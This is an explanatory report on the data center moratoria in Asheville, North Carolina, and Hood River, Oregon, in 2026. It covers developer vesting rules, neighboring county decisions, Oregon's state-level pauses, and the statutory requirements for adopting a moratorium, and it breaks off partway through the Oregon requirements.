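# Data center pauses and public consultation in Asheville and the Columbia Gorge, November 2026

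## What Asheville and Hood River did

In November 2026, Asheville, North Carolina, invited residents to comment before it writes rules for data centers, the buildings or campuses that house computer servers and their power supply and cooling. That month Hood River, Oregon, a much smaller city in the Columbia River Gorge, renewed a moratorium (a temporary halt) on applications to build data centers. No developer had proposed a data center in Asheville, and Hood River had received no application when its council first voted for the moratorium in April 2026.

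Asheville's City Council voted in June for a one-year moratorium on data centers, and the city then consulted the public on the permanent rules that are to follow it. Myers (2026) reported the consultation for public radio in *Asheville seeks public feedback on potential data center restrictions*, a headline that could give the false impression that the city had no restriction yet.

Only one city, Hood River, adopted the pause in the Columbia Gorge, a long canyon where the Columbia River forms the border between Oregon and Washington. Walker reported on November 17, in *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*, that the council had renewed a resolution it first passed in April. The Gorge has a regional planning agency, the Columbia River Gorge Commission, but the November vote was the city council's and applied only to Hood River.

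Elsewhere in the Gorge, Skamania County, Washington, unanimously adopted a moratorium on August 18, according to the local newspaper Columbia Gorge News. A week earlier, Commissioner Todd Andrews had moved for one in neighboring Klickitat County, but no one seconded the motion. Nichols reported in *Data center moratorium fails during Klickitat County Commissioners meeting despite public support* that about 150 people came to a workshop there on September 3. The county still declined to adopt a moratorium. Residents raised the matter again on November 10, according to Nichols in *More comments on data center Nov. 10 for Klickitat County Commissioners*.

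By early December 2026, each city had a temporary pause. Asheville had no permanent data center rules, only a schedule for writing them. Hood River was revising its whole development code, and there were no reports that the council had adopted the new version.

### What a data center is

A data center houses many servers, which are computers that store files, run websites or answer requests for other computers over a network. Some data centers occupy a floor of an office building. The ones that worry local governments are far larger, and the industry calls them "hyperscale." On its project page, the City of Asheville's *Data Centers Study* uses "high-density" and "hyperscale" interchangeably for a site that concentrates thousands of specialized processors for cloud computing, data storage or artificial intelligence. The city attributes the recent growth of such sites to generative AI.

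The term has no fixed threshold, which makes it hard to use in a law, but Seattle chose one for its own moratorium. The Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* defines a data center as a facility that mainly stores and processes digital data, has a power capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes and needs uninterruptible power. A megavolt-ampere measures the capacity of electrical equipment. For a data center, it is nearly the same as a megawatt (MW), the usual unit for how much electricity a site can draw at once. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average over the year, so a site using 20 MW around the clock would use about as much electricity as 16,000 homes.

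The July 2026 moratorium in Hillsboro, a city west of Portland with many data centers, applies where a data center is the "primary use" of a site. It also covers battery energy storage systems (BESS). The City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) defines primary use as accounting for more than 20% of the floor area, more than 20% of the original construction value, or more than 20% or 20 MW of the electrical capacity. A definition of this kind would normally exclude a hospital with an ordinary server room.

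Data center processors run day and night, and almost all the electricity they use becomes heat. Without cooling, they would slow down and then fail. The simplest cooling method uses fans to push the heat outdoors. Many large sites also evaporate water, which absorbs a great deal of heat and so saves electricity, but the operator has to replace the water that evaporates. Other designs circulate the same water in a closed loop, which uses much less water but usually requires more electricity for chillers. Water use therefore depends on design and climate as well as size. According to the City of Asheville, it can reach millions of gallons a day, with power demand equivalent to that of thousands of homes.

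In 2021 the council of The Dalles, a Columbia Gorge city upriver from Hood River, unanimously approved an agreement to deliver groundwater to data centers that Google planned there. The amount of water was secret, and Parks (2021) reported in *The Dalles approves controversial water deal with Google* that the city was suing to keep the company's water use private.

Most of the noise comes from cooling fans and chillers, which run continuously and give off a low-frequency hum that carries farther and passes through walls more easily than higher sounds. Servers cannot tolerate even a brief loss of electricity, so batteries supply power for the first moments of an outage until generators take over. Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) notes that many data centers in the state rely on diesel generators for backup.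 These are loud and emit exhaust when running, but they are idle most of the year.

### What a development code and a moratorium do

A development code is a city's written rules on what owners may build, where, and to what standard. Hood River's consists of two ordinances, or local laws. One governs subdivision, the splitting of land into lots. The other governs zoning, which divides the city into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. *City of Hood River Seeks Input on Development Code Update*, a city notice (Vanderpuye, 2025), describes the code as how the city carries out its comprehensive plan, the long-range statement of how it wants to grow.

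Asheville calls data centers a "currently-unregulated use," and Hood River's code likewise had no provisions written for them. When a code doesn't list a use, planners who receive an application for it usually have to decide which listed use it most resembles, perhaps a warehouse or an office. This causes problems because warehouse standards have little to do with constant cooling noise or an electrical load as large as a small town's.

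A moratorium holds off applications while a city fills a gap in its rules. Hood River's measure pauses accepting, processing and approving applications for data center development within the city, according to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*. While the measure applies, a developer cannot get a permit through the ordinary process.

Such a pause does not shut a data center that is already running. Hillsboro's version refuses applications for "new or expanded" centers, so an existing operator there may keep running but may not expand past the city's thresholds. A pause often has no effect on projects whose developers have already applied, because many states give applicants who filed in time a right, called vesting, to be judged under the rules in force when they filed, even if the city later changes them. Hood River's pause also covers processing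 and approval, which might have raised a vesting question if anyone had filed before April, but nobody had. A pause applies only within the city limits, so a developer whom Asheville turns away could look at land in the surrounding county, where the county's rules apply.

A moratorium also does not decide whether data centers will eventually be allowed. Ron Ihrig, a Klickitat County commissioner who opposed a pause, thinks some people mistakenly believe a moratorium stops data centers, according to Gorge Radio's *Klickitat Commissioners Reiterate Reasons For No Data Center Moratorium*. Ihrig is right in the long run, because developers may apply again when a pause ends, and the outcome then depends on what the permanent code allows.

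### The two cities and their timetables

Asheville, in the Blue Ridge Mountains of western North Carolina, had about 94,600 residents in the 2020 census. The city's Department of Planning & Urban Design researches and drafts development rules, the Planning and Zoning Commission reviews the draft, and the elected City Council has the final vote.

The city of Hood River has about 8,000 year-round residents and covers 3.4 square miles where the Hood River meets the Columbia, 60 miles east of Portland. Mayor Paul Blackburn and six councilors make the city's decisions, with drafts from a small planning staff. A standard data center needs about 40 acres, nearly 2% of all the land and water inside the city limits. Gorge Radio reported that no commercial or industrial parcel in the city could hold one.

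Hood River's council unanimously passed the moratorium on April 27, according to Columbia Gorge News. In August, the paper wrote that the council had passed it on April 13. According to its April report, however, the council only directed staff on April 13 to bring back a draft resolution, after Councilor Doug Stepina asked for a pause.

Hood River acted three months before Hillsboro, which approved its moratorium on July 27. Bartholomew (2026), in *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*, described Hillsboro as the first city in Oregon to enact a moratorium on new land use applications for data centers. The two measures may not have the same effect, however, since Walker calls the Hood River resolution "largely symbolic."

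The Asheville dates in the table come from the city, and the Hood River dates come from Columbia Gorge News. Dates after early December 2026 are planned.

| Date | City | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 13, 2026 | Hood River | Council discusses a pause and asks staff to draft a resolution |
| April 27, 2026 | Hood River | Council votes unanimously for a moratorium until December 31 |
| June 23, 2026 | Asheville | Council votes unanimously for a 12-month moratorium |
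| November 17, 2026 | Hood River | Columbia Gorge News reports that the council has renewed its moratorium |
| November 30, 2026 | Asheville | Scheduled opening of the online survey |
| December 1 and 9, 2026 | Asheville | Scheduled online information sessions |
| December 31, 2026 | Hood River | Original end date of the moratorium |
| February 3, 2027 | Asheville | Planning and Zoning Commission due to review draft rules |
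| June 2027 | Asheville | One-year moratorium ends unless the council extends it |
| Summer 2027 | Asheville | City Council due to consider the rules |

Serrano (2026) also reported on the Asheville sessions in Spanish for the news site Enlace Latino NC, in *Los residentes de Asheville podrán opinar en diciembre sobre las reglas*. The survey and sessions come before there is a draft for residents to read. City staff planned to start drafting toward the end of 2026, and the public may comment again once the draft reaches the commission.

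The twelve-month pause ends on June 23, 2027, and the city had not set a date for the council meeting that will take up the rules. If the council voted in July or August, it would have to extend the pause or accept some weeks with neither a moratorium nor new rules.

Hood River tied its pause to an update of its development code that was already well under way. The city won a state housing grant in 2023 to help with the update, and it finished an audit of the existing code with MIG, a consulting firm, in October 2024. Planning Director Dustin Nilsen joked in April 2026 that the code dated from a time when people thought the rotary phone was modern. City Manager Abigail Elder has said the last such review was about 20 years ago, according to Gorge Radio's *City of HR Continue Development Code Update Process*. In December 2025 the city was still collecting residents' views through short weekly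 questionnaires. The update "should be concluded by the fall," according to the council's papers for the April discussion.

That timetable makes it seem more certain than it is that the new code will contain full data center standards. Stepina expected the code to include language on data centers, but the update began as a housing project. According to an earlier council packet quoted by Columbia Gorge News, its purpose was "not to address policy issues" but to make the code easier to use and consistent with state law. Deciding how much noise a data center may make, or which districts may have one, is a policy issue. The council renewed the pause in the fall, which would be consistent with the code being unfinished, though the council could have had other reasons.

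## Deciding whether to pause before anyone applies to build

When Asheville and Hood River voted for their pauses, no developer had filed anything in either city. The councils could have waited for an application and judged it under the existing code, or asked staff to write data center rules while still accepting applications. Both chose to stop applications first. Whether that was worth doing depends largely on which rules govern a project if its developer applies before the new rules are ready.

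Some governments decided against a formal pause. The Board of Commissioners in Washington County, Oregon, which includes Hillsboro, declined on September 1 to pursue a moratorium and drafted a resolution instead, according to *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now* (Megaw, 2026). The county has few parcels that could take a data center.

In 2024, commissioners in Douglas County, Kansas, started adding data centers to the zoning rules, and staff said they would not decide any application until the rules existed. The Lawrence Journal-World observed that this hold has about the same result as a moratorium, except that a moratorium is a binding act of the commission and the hold is only a statement of what staff intend. Such a hold would give little protection in Oregon, where cities generally have 120 days to decide a complete application and must apply the rules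 in force on the day the developer filed.

### How vesting works

North Carolina and Oregon protect developers against later code changes from the day they apply to build. Courts in most American states protect a developer only once it holds a valid permit and has spent substantial money relying on it. Waiting to pause is fairly safe in those states, because a council that dislikes a project can still rewrite the code before construction starts, and the developer has to follow the new version.

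Under North Carolina's permit choice rule, if a city changes its development rules after a developer submits an application but before the city decides on it, the developer may choose which version applies. A developer that chooses the old version does not have to wait for the city to finish the change. The main limit is that review stops if the developer puts the application on hold for six months in a row or leaves the city's questions unanswered for that long. When review resumes, the city applies the rules in force at that time.

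Oregon planners call their equivalent the goalpost rule. A city must approve or deny an application under the standards that applied when the developer first submitted it. A developer can file an incomplete application to lock in the current standards, as long as it supplies what is missing within 180 days. In North Carolina, a data center developer can choose newer standards if they change after it applies, but in Oregon it would have to withdraw its application and file again.

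Much can depend on a day or two. Suppose a city's code treats data centers as warehouses, which must stand 50 feet from the property line and have no special noise limit. Staff spend ten months drafting rules that require 500 feet and limit noise at night. A company applies to build on Monday, the day before the council is due to adopt them.

In North Carolina, the company can choose the code in force on Monday and build 50 feet from its neighbors. In Oregon, Monday's code applies automatically if the company completes its application in time. If it had applied on Wednesday in either state, it would have had to build 500 feet away and meet the noise limit. The company could time its application because councils publish their agendas and the new rules would have been drafted in public for ten months.

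Now suppose the council had adopted a moratorium before the drafting began. Staff would refuse the Monday application, and the company, with no filing date to rely on, would have to apply later under the new rules. The moratorium would do much less if the company had filed before it took effect. In North Carolina, a moratorium can delay some pending applications, but the developer can still choose which rules apply when the city resumes its review. A moratorium covers every project only if the council adopts it before anyone applies, which is the strongest reason to adopt one even when no project seems to be coming.

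Salem, Oregon's capital, acted too late to pause one large project. When the city council voted unanimously in August 2026 to begin the process of adopting a moratorium, Verrus had already submitted a site plan for a $5 billion data center. The moratorium would not apply to that application, according to *Proposed data center in Salem stalled* (Frost, 2026), a radio interview with Verrus's chief executive, Nelson Abramson. Vesting determines only which rules apply, so Verrus still has to meet the city's existing standards. Abramson expected that review to take a couple of months.

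The same interview suggests another drawback of waiting. The program had invited Salem's mayor and council, but the city declined because there was now an application and any statement "may be perceived as bias or prejudgment." Officials who will rule on a particular project have to be careful what they say about it in public beforehand. A council that waits for an application may no longer be able to talk freely with residents about data centers when residents most want to talk.

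A council can also act before anyone applies, while a developer is still sounding out utilities and landowners, if it hears about the talks. In Spokane, in eastern Washington, word spread in June 2026 that a developer had approached the utility Avista about a 500 MW data center, and the city council adopted a year-long moratorium that month. The surrounding county took longer. Its commissioners split 3–2 along party lines over a nine-month pause, then unanimously approved a four-month one after weeks of criticism from residents who accused officials of secrecy, according to the local outlet RANGE Media's *Spokane County reverses course, approves four-month data center pause*. RANGE Media also reported that some commissioners had preferred to write rules without a pause, and that residents wanted to know whether a developer had already vested. Residents who learn of a project late may be unable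 to tell whether a pause would still apply to it.

### The reasons the two councils gave

Asheville's case for a pause was mainly legal. City Attorney Brad Branham said the development ordinance did not define data centers, so the city lacked the zoning classifications it would need to regulate one. He said the city had to "act now" to make sure that any data center came in under specific rules protecting the public, infrastructure and natural resources. Before the vote, Councilor Maggie Ullman said in WFDD's *A data center moratorium is on the table in Asheville* that regulation would take "an explicit legal definition of a data center," and that the city did not have one. Council members and staff were still trying to work out how data centers of different sizes would affect the city.

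Branham's argument is sound, though general rules on building safety, stormwater and noise would still have applied to a data center in Asheville, as they do to any large building. The city had no way to decide where a data center belongs or to set conditions that fit one. Because of permit choice, a developer that applied before the city adopted rules for data centers could have kept its project under the old rules.

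Asheville was also following its neighbors. WFDD listed Boone, Canton and Woodfin, which borders Asheville, among the western North Carolina towns that had already acted, along with Swain and Clay counties. As nearby places stop accepting data centers, a developer set on the region has fewer places to apply, so each remaining one becomes somewhat more likely to receive an application. That would be a reason to act even in a city that had never attracted a proposal, but it also means pauses can spread without any one council having much evidence of demand.

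In Hood River, Councilor Doug Stepina listed several concerns, including environmental harm and overstated claims about jobs. Columbia Gorge News reported that Stepina wanted to "hit the pause button" until the city finished updating its code, and at the later vote pointed to the "breakneck speed" of data center construction across the country.

The figures from Salem give some support to the concern about jobs. Abramson projected 75 to 100 long-term jobs at the Verrus site, which works out to at least $50 million of investment per job. Verrus also expected 1,000 construction jobs, and Abramson argued that these last longer than people assume because the buildings take years to finish and electricians keep working in them afterward. Companies that rent space in the building would bring their own staff. These projections come from a developer that was seeking approval for its project. Even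 so, the permanent workforce is small for the investment, and a city that wants jobs could probably get more of them from another use of the same industrial land.

Councilor Anna Cavaleri voted to have the resolution drafted but called it "a solution looking for a problem," Gorge Radio reported. No parcel is large enough for a standard data center, which supports her view.

Hood River also cannot easily add the land. The city is one of 13 designated urban areas in the Columbia River Gorge National Scenic Area, and federal law prohibits industrial development in the rest of the scenic area. In 2020 the Columbia River Gorge Commission capped the land an urban area can ever add at 50 acres in total, according to Columbia Gorge News. A standard data center, at about 40 acres, would take up most of that.

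Stepina accepted that the city did not have "a ton of land" for data centers but replied, "that doesn't mean there's no land." The city does have room for smaller ones, some of which fit on a few acres or inside an existing building, and an owner might also combine neighboring lots. But a small data center would use less water and power and make less noise than the ones that prompted the national argument. Cavaleri was right that Hood River faced little risk of a hyperscale project, but the city could still, as Stepina argued, receive an application its code was not written for.

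The lack of applications is a weaker objection to a pause than it seems. If no developer comes forward during the pause, the city gains nothing, but the only drawbacks are the staff time, which a small planning department will notice, and the loss of any developers who take the pause as a sign that they should never ask. If one does come forward, the city delays the project and can judge it under suitable rules. The choice is then between a delay of several months and the risk of decades with a badly placed building. For two cities with no data center industry to lose, the delay looks like the smaller harm.

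### Skamania and Klickitat

Two counties on the Washington side of the Gorge faced the same choice in August and decided differently. Skamania County's commissioners adopted their moratorium after eight people spoke in favor of it. Columbia Gorge News reported no speakers against it. Some speakers asked the commissioners to be proactive, and others worried about water use, pollution and noise. Washington lets a county impose a pause immediately and hold the public hearing afterward, so the commissioners could act at a single meeting.

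Klickitat County, with about 24,300 residents, had more reason to expect an application. By July developers were looking at two sites, a closed aluminum smelter near Goldendale and an orchard in Dallesport, across the river from The Dalles. A Shell Energy subsidiary was also developing a large solar and battery project, and residents speculated that a data center would use its electricity. Renly (2026) reported in *Rising tension in central Washington as farmland is eyed for energy* that a Shell Energy director declined to say whether one would.

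Klickitat also already had a rule on data centers, and it favored developers. In January 2023 the county's director of natural resources and economic development, David McClure, asked for a formal interpretation of the zoning code that would class data centers as light industry "similar to warehouses." The planning commission agreed the next month, voting 7–0 with one abstention, and found that data centers were a good target market for the county. The decision, which Columbia Gorge News called little-noticed, only interpreted the zoning code, so the county did not have to amend it.

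As a result, a data center is an outright use in the county's industrial parks, so a developer doesn't need special permission to put one there. Both known sites are in industrial park zones. The public can comment in writing during the environmental review, but the planning commission then reviews the site plan at a meeting where it takes no testimony. The elected commissioners would be involved only if someone appealed. On industrial land outside the parks, a developer would need a conditional use permit and a public hearing, Planning Director Scott Edelman told the commissioners in July, according to Columbia Gorge News.

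On August 11, Commissioner Todd Andrews moved for a six-month moratorium, but the motion failed because no one seconded it. Before anyone could discuss it, intruders broke into the broadcast with an obscene video and the meeting had to close briefly, Columbia Gorge News reported. More than 40 people spoke at the September 3 workshop, many to ask for the six-month pause. Andrews argued there that data centers look like warehouses but have very different energy and water needs, and that a pause would give the county time to hear from the public before it had to accept permit applications.

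The other two commissioners, Lori Zoller and Ron Ihrig, refused for several reasons. Zoller said an industrial project already goes through a demanding review in which state agencies and tribes can weigh in. Ihrig asked why the county suddenly needed a moratorium when people had been talking about data centers for years. Both said no project was far enough along for its developer to apply in 2026, and that the county could have a strict ordinance within 90 days, according to Columbia Gorge News. At a meeting the following week, Ihrig said he expected no rush of applications but wanted to move quickly on the ordinance, and Zoller said a moratorium would add another layer of process and delay the ordinance, Gorge Radio reported.

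Zoller is partly right about existing review, since environmental review can lead to conditions on a project. But that review takes place under a code that already treats a data center as an acceptable use of the land, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether the county wants one there. The argument about delay is harder to judge from outside. A small planning staff does lose time to hearings and paperwork, but Skamania adopted its pause at one meeting and needed only one hearing afterward.

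By refusing a pause, the commissioners took a risk on timing. In Washington, the zoning in force on the day a developer files a complete building permit application governs the project. A developer that filed for one of the industrial park sites before the new ordinance passed could hold the county to the 2023 interpretation. Refusing a pause was safe only if the commissioners were right that nobody would apply soon and that they could finish the ordinance quickly.

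The ordinance has taken longer than the commissioners said it would. Renly's *Klickitat County commissioners still pondering data center rules* reports that they had still not settled on rules after a two-hour public comment period on October 13. The headline of Renly's late-October article, *Commissioners still pondering data center rules*, indicates that this had not changed, and residents were still raising the matter on November 10. By December 2, ninety days after the workshop, there was no report of an ordinance, a moratorium or an application. With no application reported, the gamble had not yet hurt the county, but the commissioners' assurance about applications covered only 2026.

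### What a pause can cost

The case against pausing is strongest where data centers already pay for public services. Morrow and Umatilla counties, in eastern Oregon, have more than 50 of them, most belonging to Amazon, which began building there about 15 years ago. On October 20 the Umatilla city council responded to a state pause by declaring an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss." It wanted the state to stop holding data centers back. Councilors said the city could lose millions of dollars in tax revenue, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). City Manager Dave Stockdale argued that Umatilla should not have to wait for companies to abandon investments before acting.

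Not everyone in the region agreed. At the same meeting, a resident, Mary Cahill, wondered whether the town relied too much on data center money. Jim Doherty, a former Morrow County commissioner, joined a September protest at the state capitol for tighter regulation. He dismissed Amazon's community giving because the company receives tax breaks, comparing it to being paid "10 cents on the dollar" and then given another 10 cents, OPB reported.

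A city with no data centers can still give up future income by pausing. Clackamas County, south of Portland, had no applications in July 2026, and its commissioners were interested in the potential tax revenue (Bartholomew, 2026, *Data centers in Clackamas County*). A month later they were considering a moratorium. One commissioner, who was running for re-election, had said in July that the county "can and should" have data centers, but reversed course after hearing from residents. Another, Paul Savas, wanted the county to act before it received an application it was not prepared for (Bartholomew, 2026, *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium*).

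Local rules may also be out of date soon after a council adopts them. Oregon's legislature is due to take up data centers after it convenes in January 2027, and planning staff in Clackamas County warned that the county would have to amend its ordinance if the state changed the land use rules. This could justify waiting, since a council might spend a year on standards that the state then replaces, but it could equally justify a pause, which keeps applications out until the council knows what the state will do. It is a stronger argument against writing detailed local rules in a hurry.

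Local officials in eastern Oregon were angry at Governor Tina Kotek, but her pause applies only to state property. On September 8, she directed state agencies to stop work on data center requests involving state property that they had not yet approved. The order covers sales and transfers, leases and rentals, easements, rights-of-way and land use permits. It runs through July 1, 2027, unless statewide action ends it sooner (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Pauses New Data Center Projects on State Land Through July 2027*). Kotek had already moved to cancel the sale of about 32 acres of state land to Verrus in Salem, although the first phase of that project does not need the land.

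The September order did not apply to private land. At the time, local officials expected it to make little difference to them. Kotek supported a statewide moratorium, but Megaw noted that the state had no authority to impose one. David Sykes, who chairs the Morrow County commissioners, said counties should make the decisions about private property. The county's planner did not think any projects under way there involved state land.

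By October, Kotek had also told the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), the state's pollution regulator, to pause certain air and water permits for data centers through July. Projects on private land can need those permits. In September, for instance, DEQ had opened public comment on an air permit for another Amazon data center near Boardman. OPB said the combined effect amounted to a statewide moratorium. That is nearly true for large projects that still need one of the paused permits, but cities and counties may still accept and approve land use applications.

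Oregon has separately paused some of its tax breaks for data centers. Kotek signed the measure in 2026. Clackamas County identifies it as House Bill 4084 and says it took effect on June 6 and lasts one year. Developers can still build without the tax breaks.

| Oregon measure | What it stops | Until |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 4084 | New state tax exemptions for data centers | June 2027 |
| Governor's order of September 8 | Unapproved data center requests involving state property | July 1, 2027 |
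| Governor's instruction to DEQ | Certain air and water permits for data centers | July 2027 |

While the tax break is suspended, a new data center in Oregon would pay more to local governments from the start, so a city that turned one away would give up more revenue. But fewer developers are likely to apply on those terms, and a large data center might be unable to get its state permits before July anyway. Hood River therefore gave up even less revenue by renewing its pause in November than it did with its first vote in April.

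The state has also begun to address a common complaint, that households pay for the power lines and substations data centers need. Under a 2025 law, the POWER Act, regulators in July approved a 29.7% rate increase for the 18 data centers served by Portland General Electric, which let the utility cut residential bills by 1.3%, according to Columbia Gorge News. Where a state has already shifted those costs, a city has one less reason to pause, though changing electricity rates doesn't resolve where a data center goes or how loud it is.

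### The experience of The Dalles

The nearest large example for Hood River is The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people some 20 miles upriver, where Google opened a data center in 2006 and has expanded since. In December 2022 the city dropped its lawsuit over Google's water use and released the records. They showed that the company used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total and nearly three times as much as five years earlier. Google was planning two more data centers there at the time.

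Those figures are five years old, and Google's present use could be higher or lower depending on the cooling in its newer buildings. Water use also varies between data centers. Verrus's project in Salem would use a projected 39 million gallons a year, about a ninth as much as Google used then. Abramson compared that to three sit-down restaurants, but each restaurant would have to use more than 35,000 gallons a day, several times what a typical one does.

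In return, The Dalles got construction work and permanent jobs after losing its aluminum smelter, and Google agreed to pay for improvements to the water system as part of the 2021 deal. Google also makes payments to local governments, but it negotiated them in exchange for long exemptions from property tax on its buildings and equipment, so the value of the investment is a poor guide to how much money reaches the city. A council weighing lost revenue needs to know what a company would pay after exemptions, and for how many years.

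When the council in The Dalles approved the water agreement, residents could not weigh the bargain properly because they did not know how much water was involved. A council that has no applicant yet is better placed to require that information from later applicants. Developers have already been considering two places in Klickitat County, and one is a closed smelter, like the site where Google planned its newer data centers in The Dalles. At an August meeting in Dallesport, a commissioner of the county's public utility district stressed that data centers pay for their own power, and Columbia Gorge News reported that some in the audience were skeptical.

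## Adopting a pause that state law supports

State law controls how a council may adopt a pause. North Carolina and Oregon both have statutes on development moratoria that require notice, a public hearing and written reasons. Oregon's conditions are much harder to meet, and they limit most zoning-related pauses to 120 days at first. Asheville's pause appears to satisfy the North Carolina statute. Hood River's pause was more than twice as long as Oregon's limit, and it is unclear whether the city meant it to be a moratorium in the legal sense.

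### The North Carolina requirements

Section 160D-107 of North Carolina's General Statutes, *Moratoria*, lets cities and counties pause any development approval that the law requires, including zoning permits, building permits and subdivision plats (maps that divide land into lots). A council may not use a moratorium to gain time to write new rules on housing, but that restriction does not affect data centers.

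A council that wants to pause for more than 60 days has to publish two notices of a public hearing. The first must appear 10 to 25 days before the hearing and the second in a different calendar week, according to the UNC School of Government, which trains the state's local officials. For a shorter pause, one newspaper notice a week before the hearing is enough. A council can skip the notice and hearing only if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety.

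Developers as well as residents can see the notices, but a developer that files before the vote keeps permit choice only if its application is complete. The school cites a 2022 appeals court decision from Ashe County on this point.

In the ordinance, the council must state four things: the problem and why the alternatives it considered would not solve it; the approvals it is pausing and how pausing them will help; the end date and why the pause needs to last that long; and what the city will do during the pause and when.

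Some projects may continue during a moratorium. Unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety, the statute exempts a project if the developer:

- holds a valid building permit
- has filed an application for a special use permit, which a city grants case by case, and the city has accepted it as complete
- has an approved site-specific vesting plan
- has already spent substantial money in good faith, relying on an earlier valid approval
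- has filed a subdivision plat that the city accepted for review before it called the hearing

A developer with any other complete application has to wait until the pause ends, when permit choice applies.

The exemptions can favor the largest projects, whose developers often start years ahead. A week before Charlotte's council adopted a pause in June 2026, a presentation by the City of Charlotte (2026) listed how the pause would affect particular projects. A 400 MW hyperscale campus with more than 2.3 million square feet of data center space was exempt because the council had approved its zoning plan in 2025, and a 12 MW data center already in permitting was also exempt. A 3 MW project of up to 40,000 square feet had to wait because it still needed a rezoning. Asheville had no such projects to classify when it considered its own pause.

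Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a state court to block it, and the courts must give the case priority. The city has to prove that it followed the required procedure. *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady 2023) describes that burden more broadly, as covering the statute's requirements for moratoria in general. On that reading, a city might also have to defend its reasons, including its explanation of why nothing short of a moratorium would be enough.

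### Asheville's ordinance

The Asheville council adopted Ordinance 5238 after a 17-minute hearing. According to Asheville City Council's *Minutes for June 23, 2026, City Council Meeting* (2026), five people spoke in favor. One thought a year was a long time to rule out negotiating money and other benefits for the community.

The city had advertised the hearing on June 12 and June 19. The timing met the statute because the first notice appeared 11 days ahead, a day more than the minimum, and the second the following week. Staff moved fast, placing the first notice before the council's planning committee had voted to recommend the moratorium. At the committee's meeting, Councilor Kim Roney thanked the staff for helping the council act "before we end up getting applications in," 828newsNOW reported. Roney said that developers elsewhere in North Carolina had moved projects forward before moratoria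 took effect.

The development code did not define a data center, so staff borrowed a definition from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which government agencies use to sort businesses by activity. The moratorium applies to any new development, use or change of use that would "reasonably fall under" code 518210, for data processing, hosting and related services. It also applies to any facility that does equivalent work. Roney asked whether this included cryptocurrency mining, one of 32 activities listed under the code, and Assistant Planning Director Chris Collins confirmed that it did.

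The moratorium exempts server rooms that are clearly secondary to another permitted use, as long as the owner does not offer data processing to outside users as a primary service. But Asheville, unlike Seattle, set no minimum size, so a company cannot put up even a small building and rent out the servers inside, whatever the building's power demand. Councilor Sage Turner wanted to learn more about "micro-nodes," or very small data centers, and whether the city would allow them.

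An industry code is also an awkward way to define a building. Read literally, the wording could cover the ordinary office of a data processing company whose servers are in another state, although the word "reasonably" gives staff some room to avoid that. For a one-year pause, a slightly broad definition probably does less harm than one a developer could get around, but it would not be good enough for permanent rules.

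The minutes summarize the ordinance but do not reproduce it. They show what the council had in front of it on each of the four required statements:

| Required statement | What staff and councilors put forward |
|---|---|
| The problem, and why alternatives are inadequate | Heavy demand for power and water, noise and heat, and no definition in the code; Turner's motion added that the city had "exhausted other options" |
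| The approvals paused, and how this helps | New development, uses and changes of use under the industry code, so that staff can first write a definition and standards |
| An end date, and why the length is necessary | One year, because staff need time to study data centers and draft, review and adopt rules |
| Planned actions and their schedule | Four phases: research, selected public engagement, drafting, then hearings and adoption |

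The explanation of alternatives is the weakest of these. The minutes do not list the options that Turner's motion described as exhausted. Staff did explain that permit decisions would be harder to defend if the city kept using the existing code. But the council could have adopted a short definition right away and required case-by-case approval for anything that fit it. If the city doesn't explain in the ordinance why it rejected that kind of interim rule, a challenger could cite the omission.

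City Attorney Brad Branham told the council that the moratorium would not affect a data center with an existing vested right, which is consistent with the statute's exemptions. The procedure was careful, and a challenger would have trouble attacking the notice, the hearing or the scope.

### Whether one year is a legal maximum

The statute requires a moratorium to be reasonable in length for the conditions that led to it, and to last no longer than the city needs to resolve them. It sets no one-year maximum, although 828newsNOW reported before the vote that staff were recommending "the maximum one-year period." The one-year figure comes from lawyers. Branham advised that the pause should last a year or less and told the council that the US Supreme Court had suggested it would be skeptical of anything longer.

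The suggestion comes from *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the Court decided in 2002. Two moratoria had kept landowners near Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months. The landowners argued that this was a taking of their property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation, and asked the Court to treat every moratorium as a taking, however short. The Court refused, holding that judges should weigh the circumstances of each case and consider the economic effect on the property as a whole, including its value once the pause is over. It said that moratoria of more than a year might well deserve special skepticism, but decided that the complicated planning around the lake justified 32 months, as the UNC School of Government explains.

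One year is therefore a cautious choice. A longer pause could survive a constitutional challenge, and Asheville's owners would have an especially weak claim because they lost only one possible use of their land. In the school's example of a moratorium that became a taking, owners in Rancho Palos Verdes, California, had been unable to build homes on their lots for 30 years.

The state statute sets the more serious test for Asheville, because a pause of less than a year can still be too long if the city needs less time. Charlotte's council chose 150 days, from June 8 to November 5, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In a 2008 UNC School of Government survey of the state's cities and counties, the typical moratorium lasted six months, so an opponent could fairly ask why Asheville needed twice as long.

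The city's best justification for a year-long pause is its work schedule. Planning and Urban Design Director Stephanie Dahl told the committee that staff would spend the first several months studying other communities' regulations, electrical demand, water use and site design. Drafting, public comment and two rounds of review follow. A year seems reasonable for that much work, particularly in a city still repairing damage from Tropical Storm Helene in 2024. That length would be harder to justify if staff fell behind the schedule the council relied on when choosing it.

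### The Oregon requirements

Under sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, a city may not adopt a moratorium unless it first meets the conditions in section 197.520. Public.Law's *Manner of declaring moratorium* reproduces that section.

A moratorium is a pattern or practice of delaying or stopping the permits that owners need to divide land or build on it, whatever the government calls the measure. Refusing a permit because the project violates the existing code does not count.

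The Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA), a state body that hears challenges to local land use decisions, has applied this definition broadly. The city of Stayton had turned down a request to annex and subdivide land only because it would not consider annexations until it had updated its inventory of buildable land. In 1999 the board ruled that this was a moratorium, according to *Moratoria*, the State of Oregon's digest of the board's rulings.

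A city must notify the state's Department of Land Conservation and Development in writing at least 45 days before the final public hearing. It must then hold the hearing and adopt written findings that establish either a shortage of public facilities or a compelling need.

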